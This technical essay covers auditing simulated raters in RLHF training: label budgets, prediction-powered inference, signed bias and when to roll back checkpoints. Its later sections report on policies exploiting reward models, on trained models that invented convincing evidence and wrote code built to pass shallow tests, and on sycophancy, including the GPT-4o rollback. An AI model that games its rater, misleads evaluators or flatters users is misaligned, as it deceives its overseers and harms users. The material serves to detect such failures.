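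While people label a checkpoint's outputs, the developer can pause training or let it continue unchecked. Suppose a run uses 64 processors at $3 an hour each, or $4,608 a day, and labeling takes three days. Pausing wastes $13,824 of processor time whatever the labels show, while continuing wastes that amount only if they show that the developer must return to the checkpoint. Continuing is therefore cheaper on average, as long as the developer saves the checkpoint and is willing to discard the later work. Pausing makes more sense if the processors can do something else in the meantime.

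Longer delays make checks during training useless. If labels take three weeks, a 20-day run finishes before the first result arrives.

### Prediction-powered inference

Rater scores are much cheaper than human labels, and a method called prediction-powered inference combines the two. It estimates how people would judge the current policy, for example how often they would prefer its answers to a baseline's. Suppose the developer wants that win rate:

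1. The current policy and the baseline both answer 10,000 prompts, and the rater picks the better answer to each. It prefers the current policy's answer on 70% of prompts.
2. People judge a random 700 of these pairs without seeing the rater's choices. They prefer the current policy's answer on 59%.
3. On the same 700 pairs, the rater prefers the current policy's answer on 71%, so it overstates the win rate by 12 points.
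4. The developer subtracts those 12 points from the 70% for all 10,000 pairs and gets 58%.

The 700 labels alone would have given 59%. The rater's scores improve on this because they show that the 700 pairs happened to favor the current policy slightly, by 71% to 70%. In general,

estimate = rater's average on all outputs + average of (human score − rater's score) on the labeled outputs

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that this estimate is unbiased for any number of labels. It can still be imprecise. If the rater's scores have little to do with people's, subtracting them adds noise, and the result is worse than using the labels alone. The usual remedy is to multiply the rater's contribution by a weight λ:

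estimate = human average on the labeled outputs + λ × (rater's average on all outputs − rater's average on the labeled outputs)

With a weight of 0, the estimate uses only the human labels, and a weight of 1 gives the previous formula. In the example, a weight of 0.5 gives 58.5%. The best weight depends on how closely the two sets of scores vary together. With that weight, the estimate is never less precise than one from the labels alone. But the developer has to estimate the weight from the labels, and a small batch may give a poor value.

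Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives a formula for how many ordinary labels the combination is worth:

effective labels = n / [1 − ρ² × (1 − n/N)]

Here n is the number of human labels, N is the total number of outputs the rater scores, and ρ is the correlation between human scores and the rater's. If ρ is 0.8 and the supply of rater scores is unlimited, 700 human labels combined with those scores give an estimate as precise as about 1,940 human labels alone. The equivalent number falls to about 1,730 with 10,000 rater scores and to about 1,200 with 2,000 rater scores.

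The benefit shrinks when the policy has been optimized against the rater. In the earlier example with purely random errors, the correlation falls from 0.8 on the old policy's outputs to about 0.42 on the best-of-1,000 outputs. At 0.42, even with unlimited rater scores, 700 labels give only as much precision as about 850 labels would alone.

Arawjo advises using a rater this way only if ρ² is at least 0.4, and ignoring its scores if ρ² is below 0.2. If a policy wins about half its comparisons and the rater errs equally in both directions, the correlation ρ is 2a − 1, where a is pairwise agreement, so the two thresholds correspond to 82% and 72% agreement. A correlation of 0.42 gives a ρ² of 0.18, so the rater in the example would go from clearly useful to not worth including.

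Prediction-powered inference helps much less in estimating the rater's agreement rate, because nobody can tell whether the rater agrees with a person until that person has judged the pair. The nearest substitute is the rater's confidence. Suppose a reward model agrees with people on 80% of pairs, and its stated confidence is perfectly calibrated and spread evenly between 60% and 100%. Then ρ² is only 0.08, which reduces the 683 pairs in the first calculation to about 626. A developer can therefore expect to pay for nearly all the labels in a fidelity test. The method saves more on measuring the policy's real improvement, and its correction term also provides the rater's signed bias.

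Using the rater's scores without correction can produce false findings even when its agreement with people is high. In Arawjo's simulations with ratings on a scale, uncorrected scores produced the most false findings when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90 on common measures, a range researchers often describe as almost perfect. With 10,000 comparisons, the standard error of a win rate is at most half a percentage point. If the rater's bias raises one model's win rate by 3 points, that error is at least six standard errors and looks like overwhelming evidence that the model is better.

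### Why the correcting labels must be on-policy

The correction works because the labeled outputs are a random sample of the outputs the estimate describes. If the labels come from an old holdout, the developer subtracts the rater's bias on the old policy's outputs, which may differ a lot from its bias on current outputs.

Suppose the rater overstated the old policy's win rate by 2 points and overstates the current policy's by 12. If the rater's estimate for the current policy is 70%, correcting it with old labels gives 68%, but people would prefer the current policy only 58% of the time. More old labels would make the wrong estimate look more certain. In the example with purely random errors, even a million old labels would have shown no need for correction, because the rater's errors averaged zero on the old policy's outputs.

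Dorner and colleagues reach the same conclusion for comparisons between finished models. A judge's bias can vary widely from one model to the next, so developers have to estimate it again for each model. The same applies during training, because each checkpoint is in effect another model.

As in a fidelity test, the developer must choose the labeled outputs at random, or weight them to make up for any oversampling. Using labels already used to revise the judge's prompt would make the correction too small. Arawjo recommends at least 30 labels for each model or condition and treats 15 as the minimum. These numbers keep the method stable but don't guarantee a useful margin.

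### A limit on what a rater can save

Dorner and colleagues proved a limit on how many human labels any correction of this kind can save when scores have two values, such as acceptable or unacceptable. Given a random sample of human labels and any number of rater scores, no unbiased method can make the human labels worth more than 1/(1 − ρ²) times as many labels used alone. If the rater's agreement with people is at least 50% but no higher than the policy's own score, ρ² is at most one half, so the rater can save at most half the labels.

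To see where the limit comes from, suppose people accept 90% of the policy's answers and the rater agrees with people on 90% of answers. The rater then makes as many mistakes as the policy does. If it catches every bad answer, all its mistakes are good answers that it rejects, so half its rejections are wrong. In that case ρ² is 0.44, and the developer still needs 56% of the labels they would need without the rater. If the rater's mistakes are instead all bad answers that it accepts, it accepts everything, and its scores don't reduce the number of labels needed.

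High agreement doesn't guarantee that a simulated rater will reduce the number of fresh labels needed. If a policy's true acceptance rate were 95%, a rater that rejected a random 5% of its answers would agree with people 90.5% of the time and have no average bias, but its scores would contain no information about which answers were bad.

The condition matters because a rater that makes half as many mistakes as the policy could save up to three quarters of the labels. Judging can be much easier than doing the task, and a developer who trains a small policy against a much stronger judge may have such a rater. When Dorner and colleagues tested judges from 2024 on multiple-choice questions, savings exceeded half only when the leading models of the time judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no verdicts helped a little. When GPT-4 judged chatbot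 answers, the savings sometimes approached half but never reached it.

Comparisons with a baseline often don't meet the theorem's condition. If people prefer the current policy 58% of the time and the rater agrees with them on 75% of pairs, the rater's agreement is higher than the policy's score, so the limit of one half doesn't apply. The saving can still be small. By the 2a − 1 formula, for a policy with a near-even win rate, 75% agreement saves about 25% of the labels, and saving half takes about 85% agreement. The open-weight judges that Mukherjee and Sitaram tested on MT-Bench averaged 69.7% agreement with both orders combined, which would save about 16%.

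### A budget for one training run

The following plan is for a 20-day run on the 64 processors described above, which costs $92,160 in processor time. It uses trained labelers at the assumed $6 per judgment.

| Batch | Judgments | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy, pairs of its own answers | 450 | $2,700 |
| Checkpoints at days 5, 10 and 15, 450 pairs each | 1,350 | $8,100 |
| Reserve for one batch triggered by a change in the outputs | 450 | $2,700 |
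| Release candidate, pairs of its own answers | 900 | $5,400 |
| Release candidate against the previous release | 700 | $4,200 |
| Anchor items | 400 | $2,400 |
| Second judgments for the human benchmark | 200 | $1,200 |
| Allowance of 20% for discarded labels and correlated labelers | 890 | $5,340 |
| Total | 5,340 | $32,040 |

Batches of 450 are large enough to detect a fall in agreement from 80% to 70% with 80% power, even if five tests are each run at the stricter 1% level. The 900 pairs for the release candidate are enough to estimate agreement to within 3 points if it is around 70%, and the 700 comparisons are enough to estimate the win rate to within about 4 points. The plan costs $5,340 with crowdworkers and about $200,000 with experts.

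The plan adds about 35% to the cost of this run. For a run that costs $5 million, the same labels would add less than 1%. A team that can't afford the whole plan could label 290 pairs from the starting policy and 290 from the final one, which would cost $3,480 with trained labelers. Comparing the two sets would usually detect a 10-point fall, but only after training had ended.

A batch of labels is the best value at the early checkpoint. If the rater has failed by day 5 and the labels arrive on day 8, the developer can stop the run and save 12 days, or $55,296. A batch costs $2,700 and detects four out of five such failures, so it pays for itself if the chance of failure by then is above about 6%. A batch at the day-15 checkpoint leaves only two days to save, so the chance of failure would have to exceed 37% for it to pay for itself. A developer who can afford only one batch during training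 should schedule it early, unless the rater is likely to fail only later in the run.

Prediction-powered inference makes a modest difference to this budget. If the rater's correlation with people is 0.5 and it scores 10,000 comparisons, the 700 labels against the previous release give about the same precision as 910 labels would alone. The extra 210 would have cost about $1,270. An LLM judge at 12 cents per comparison would cost $1,200, so the developer would barely break even. The method is more attractive with a reward model, which is much cheaper to run, or with expert labelers, whose 210 extra labels would cost almost $8,000.

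Reusing a holdout costs nothing, but the simulated rater's score on it is the same at every checkpoint. Collecting a holdout of 5,000 pairs at the same $6 per pair would have cost $30,000, about as much as the whole plan. By the earlier calculation, those 5,000 pairs, when reweighted to account for best-of-16 selection, are worth about 73 fresh pairs, which would cost $438.

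## Reading the two results together and deciding what to do

A holdout and a fresh batch give two agreement rates for the same simulated rater, and the developer's next step depends on both. The raw rates are hard to compare because people agree with each other more on some pairs than on others. Dividing the rater's agreement above chance by people's own allows for this:

relative agreement = (rater–human agreement − 50%) / (human–human agreement − 50%)

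Suppose the rater agrees with people on 75% of holdout pairs, while two people agree on 80%. Relative agreement is (75 − 50)/(80 − 50), or 0.83. If the two rates on fresh pairs are 62.5% and 65%, relative agreement is still 0.83, although the rater's raw agreement with people has fallen by 12.5 points.

The table below treats relative agreement of 0.8 or more as good. That threshold is a judgment call, and the ratio can be imprecise. If the rater agrees with people on 65% of pairs and people agree with each other on 70%, the ratio is 0.75. But with a sample of 200 second judgments, the human rate is uncertain by about 6 points, so the ratio could be anywhere from 0.57 to 1.1. A developer with a result near the threshold should collect more second judgments before acting.

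| Holdout | Fresh | Likely causes | Check that separates them | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | The rater still matches people, or both make the same mistakes | Tasks with known answers, judged by people | Continue if people judge these tasks well; otherwise repair the labeling |
| Good | Poor | The policy exploits the rater, its outputs have changed harmlessly, or the labelers' standards have changed | Anchor items, then signed bias against a baseline | Exploitation: return to an earlier checkpoint and retrain the rater. Harmless change: retrain the rater and continue. New standards: repair the labeling |
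| Poor | Good | The holdout is faulty or unusually hard, or the fresh labelers saw the rater's verdicts | New blind judgments of pairs from both sets | Faulty or unrepresentative holdout: replace it and continue. Influenced labelers: label the fresh batch again |
| Poor | Poor | The rater is bad, or the labels are | Agreement between people | People agree: retrain the rater and return to a checkpoint from before its use. People disagree: repair the labeling |

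### Choosing the action

After heavy optimization, the rater will probably agree well with held-out human labels but poorly with fresh human judgments. If the policy has only moved to outputs unfamiliar to the rater, those outputs may be better than the old ones, and the developer can keep the policy while retraining the rater. If the policy has learned to exploit the rater, continuing from the same checkpoint is risky because retraining the rater may not undo what the policy has learned, as Wolf and colleagues found.

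The developer should choose which checkpoint to return to by its human win rate over a fixed baseline, since the rater's score probably rose throughout training. The earlier budget covers that comparison only for the release candidate, and each additional checkpoint would cost another $4,200.

Retraining the rater on fresh pairs can also fail to remove a bias. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) point out that a policy influences the judgments used to train it, because the judges compare only its outputs. They built a policy whose better answers tended to contain the word "AI", so a reward model trained on its outputs learned to score answers containing the word higher. GPT-4.1 supplied the preferences, and a human survey found a similar pattern. They then repeatedly retrained the reward model on new outputs and restarted the policy's training. The word still spread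 quickly in the second and third rounds. Retraining largely stopped the spread in the fifth, but the policy's win rate also rose more slowly.

By the later rounds, most of the new pairs had the word in both answers, and such pairs can't show whether people like the word itself. A developer who has found a bad habit should therefore include pairs in which only one answer has it, for example by pairing current outputs with earlier ones.

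It is less common for a rater to agree poorly with the holdout labels but well with fresh judgments, and this result deserves some suspicion. The holdout may consist of deliberately deceptive pairs, like the adversarial part of LLMBar, in which case it is still useful as a stress test. The fresh pairs may also be too easy, if they compare a strong policy with a weak baseline. But if labelers could see the rater's verdicts, the developer has to discard the fresh result.

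When both results are poor, the developer should check the labels before blaming the rater. Labelers may not notice a fault in the software that records their choices. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 crowdworkers to choose between pairs of AI answers and then explain their choices. In 200 cases, the explanation page presented the rejected answer as the one they had chosen. The crowdworkers missed 91% of these swaps, and some defended the answer they had rejected. Wu also describes a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, the dataset that Razin and colleagues used. People found the bug only by inspecting the data months after release, and correcting it changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples.

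Faulty training labels may barely affect a holdout score. When Wu reversed a random 10% of the labels used to train a reward model, its pairwise accuracy fell by only 0.9 points. Random reversals mostly make a reward model less confident and have less effect on its ordering of outputs. Reversals concentrated on the closest pairs did far more damage. When 30% of labels were reversed this way, two quite different reward models lost nearly all their ability to separate good answers from bad ones.

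An easy check for recording errors is to plant pairs with an obvious winner, such as a sensible answer beside an answer to a different question. If the software records all of 50 such pairs correctly, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 6% on the rate of recording errors. This check doesn't show that people can judge harder pairs, so the developer still needs second judgments. If people disagree on pairs that should be easy to judge, clearer instructions or better-qualified labelers will help more than another version of the rater.

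### Closer outputs and signed bias

The rater's agreement with fresh human judgments can fall merely because current outputs are closer in quality, as in the earlier example with purely random errors. A fall therefore doesn't prove that the policy is exploiting the rater, though people often read it that way.

Relative agreement corrects for much of this effect. Signed bias, which here means the rater's predicted win rate over a baseline minus the human win rate, is more direct evidence of exploitation.

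The rater makes more mistakes when two answers are close, but it should be about as likely to make one whichever model wrote the better answer. Such mistakes pull the predicted win rate toward 50%. Suppose the current policy's answer is better on 60% of prompts and the rater picks the better answer 80% of the time, whichever model wrote it. The rater will report a win rate of 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 40%, or 56%. A predicted win rate that is above 50% and well above the human one suggests that the rater's mistakes favor the current policy.

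Some signed bias is normal after any optimization, even when training was worthwhile. The warning sign is a bias that grows from one checkpoint to the next while the human win rate stays flat or falls. Reading the pairs where the simulated rater and people disagree may then reveal a shared feature, such as invented citations.

Three mistakes can distort the calculation. The first is computing a reward model's predicted win rate by counting the answers it scores higher instead of averaging its probabilities. If it gives the current policy a 60% chance of winning on every prompt, counting gives a predicted win rate of 100% instead of 60%. The second is ignoring bias that existed before training. The rater may have already favored the policy's style, so the developer should also measure the starting policy's signed bias against the same baseline. The third is using a baseline trained against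 the same rater, because it may have learned the same habits, and the two undeserved advantages would then cancel.

### A predicted 75% and an observed 52%

Suppose an LLM judge compares a release candidate with the previous release on 700 prompts. It prefers the candidate's answer on 525, or 75%. People judge the same pairs without seeing the judge's verdicts and prefer the candidate on 364, or 52%. The 95% interval for the human win rate is

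52% ± 1.96 × √(0.52 × 0.48 / 700) = 52% ± 3.7 points

The true rate is therefore probably between 48.3% and 55.7%. This range includes 50%, so the human labels don't show that the candidate is better. On Arena's scale, the judge predicted that the candidate would lead by 191 points, but the lead estimated from the human labels was 14 points.

The signed bias is 23 points. Its uncertainty depends on how often the judge and people disagree, because both judged the same pairs. Suppose they disagree on 245 of the 700 pairs, with the judge favoring the candidate on 203 and the previous release on 42. The difference of 161 is 23% of 700, and the 95% interval for the bias is about 19 to 27 points. The 65% agreement rate could simply mean that the pairs are hard to judge, but the judge's disagreements favor the candidate by almost five to one.

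Careless human labeling could explain part of the gap, since random mistakes also pull the human win rate toward 50%. If two people agree on 70% of these pairs and their errors are independent, each picks the better answer about 82% of the time. With a true win rate of 75%, people would then report about 66%, so random human error accounts for at most 9 of the 23 points. For carelessness alone to reduce 75% to 52%, people would have to be right only 54% of the time, and two of them would agree on barely half the pairs.

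The developer should not release the candidate because of the judge's 75%. If the judge's signed bias for the starting policy was near zero, exploitation is the most likely explanation. The next steps are to read the 203 pairs, return to a checkpoint that people prefer, and retrain the judge or rewrite its instructions. The developer then has to test the revised judge on a new batch.

If the starting policy had a signed bias of 20 points, the judge probably favored its style from the beginning. Returning to an earlier checkpoint would not fix that, so the developer would have to replace or correct the judge.

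### What good fresh agreement leaves open

High agreement with fresh human judgments shows that the rater predicts how people judge current outputs, but not that those judgments are right. If people and the rater both prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant correct one, agreement will be high and signed bias will be near zero.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training a model for approval makes people's judgments less accurate. They used two tasks with known answers. In one, a seven-billion-parameter model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In the other, a similar-sized model wrote Python programs.

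The researchers trained the question-answering model with PPO against two reward models, one fitted to human judgments of arguments for this task and one to general preferences from Chatbot Arena. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, which imitated how people had checked programs in a pilot study. 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students judged answers to 250 questions per task, without knowing whether each answer came from before or after training. They had three minutes for each question and ten for each program, and earned more for correct judgments.

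| | Change in human approval | Human error rate, before and after training | Wrong answers that people approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' actual correctness barely changed. People used the full three minutes on questions before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so lack of effort doesn't explain their errors. The trained question-answering model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the simple tests people tried.

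The experiment is weaker evidence about ordinary training than it first appeared. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the experiment's code cut the passages so short that 86–88% of examples lacked the information needed to answer. The reward models were never given the passages. The policy could therefore hardly learn to answer correctly, and the main way left to earn reward was to sound correct. When Chandna, Fluri and Carroll used a newer model and supplied the full passages for the general-reward setting, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. They did not repeat the human study or rerun the other two settings, though they found that the code for the programming setting also cut off about a third of the prompts.

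*Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from the original researchers. They say they deliberately withheld the passages from the task-specific reward model to imitate people who lack time to check a long text, and that many companies also truncate inputs. The critics convincingly question how often normal training would produce such a policy. But the human error rates are still informative, because people saw the passages and still approved more wrong answers after training.

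More recent work finds that people may reward harmful outputs even when those outputs contain no factual errors. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic responses, which flatter or agree with the user too readily, 0.38 points higher for quality. They also trusted the model more, felt more strongly that they were in the right, and were less willing to repair a conflict. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined user feedback from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, and found above-average rates of thumbs-up for conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower the user in ways the user might regret. These conversations were a small share of the total, and the result could partly reflect a real wish to defer to the model.

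Optimization can magnify such a preference. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove that best-of-n makes agreement with a user's false belief more common when the reward model tends to rank agreeing answers higher. Suppose 30% of answers agree with the false belief and all of them fall, evenly spread, in the top half of the ranking. Best-of-16 almost always selects from the top half, so the share of agreeing answers doubles to 60%. If labelers share the reward model's preference, testing whether their judgments match the model's will not reveal the problem.

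The usual suggestions are giving labelers more time, hiring experts and testing people on tasks with known answers. More time should help when the evidence is available but long. At 250 words a minute, reading a 5,000-token passage takes about 15 minutes, five times as long as Wen and colleagues allowed. Experts can catch errors that a layperson would miss even with unlimited time. But Wen and colleagues varied neither time nor expertise, so their study doesn't show how much either would have helped.

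To measure the problem directly, the developer can mix tasks with known answers into the fresh batch and record how often people approve wrong outputs from the old and current policies. Detecting a rise as large as the one from 41.0% to 65.1% takes only about 64 wrong outputs from each policy, and detecting the rise found for programs takes about 108. Questions of taste or personal advice have no known answers, so for those the developer can ask experts to judge one named fault at a time, or ask users again after they have acted on the advice.

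### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI's withdrawal of a ChatGPT update in April 2025 shows how fresh human feedback can support the wrong decision. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company released the update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, over April 24 and 25. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. In response, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday, April 27, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

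Before the release, OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good, especially those testing behavior. They covered mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. OpenAI had also run an A/B test, giving a small group of users the new version and comparing their responses with other users'. Based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, the group seemed to like the new version.

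Some expert testers had said that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. They had not specifically reported sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, although its staff had discussed the risk. It released the update because the user signals were positive, and later called that decision wrong. Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was trusting automated evaluations and A/B tests over the testers.

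The update had also added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company called this an early assessment and published no experiment that isolated the effect of the ratings. It had said in an earlier notice, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback in the update and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

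OpenAI then promised to treat behavior problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also added sycophancy tests to its release process, gave more weight to hands-on testing, and planned an optional trial phase for some updates. In its first notice, it said it would give long-term satisfaction more weight when using feedback.

The rollback showed the limits of both the fixed offline tests and short-term user approval. The tests missed a change in behavior they weren't designed to catch, and user approval missed it too, even though that feedback was on-policy and came from real users. The A/B test used the same kind of rating as the new reward, so any liking for flattery could raise both. In the table, this case is closest to good agreement on both checks, although OpenAI published no agreement rates.

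The case supports expert reading, targeted tests and observation over a longer period. We can't tell from it how reliable the testers' unease was, because OpenAI did not report how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out well. Blocking every release that feels slightly off would have drawbacks, but testers can turn a vague concern into a measurement. If they suspect that a model has become too agreeable, they can write prompts in which a user states a false belief and have experts check whether each model endorses it. Having both the old and new versions answer about 200 prompts would usually be enough to detect a rise in endorsements from 10% to 20%.
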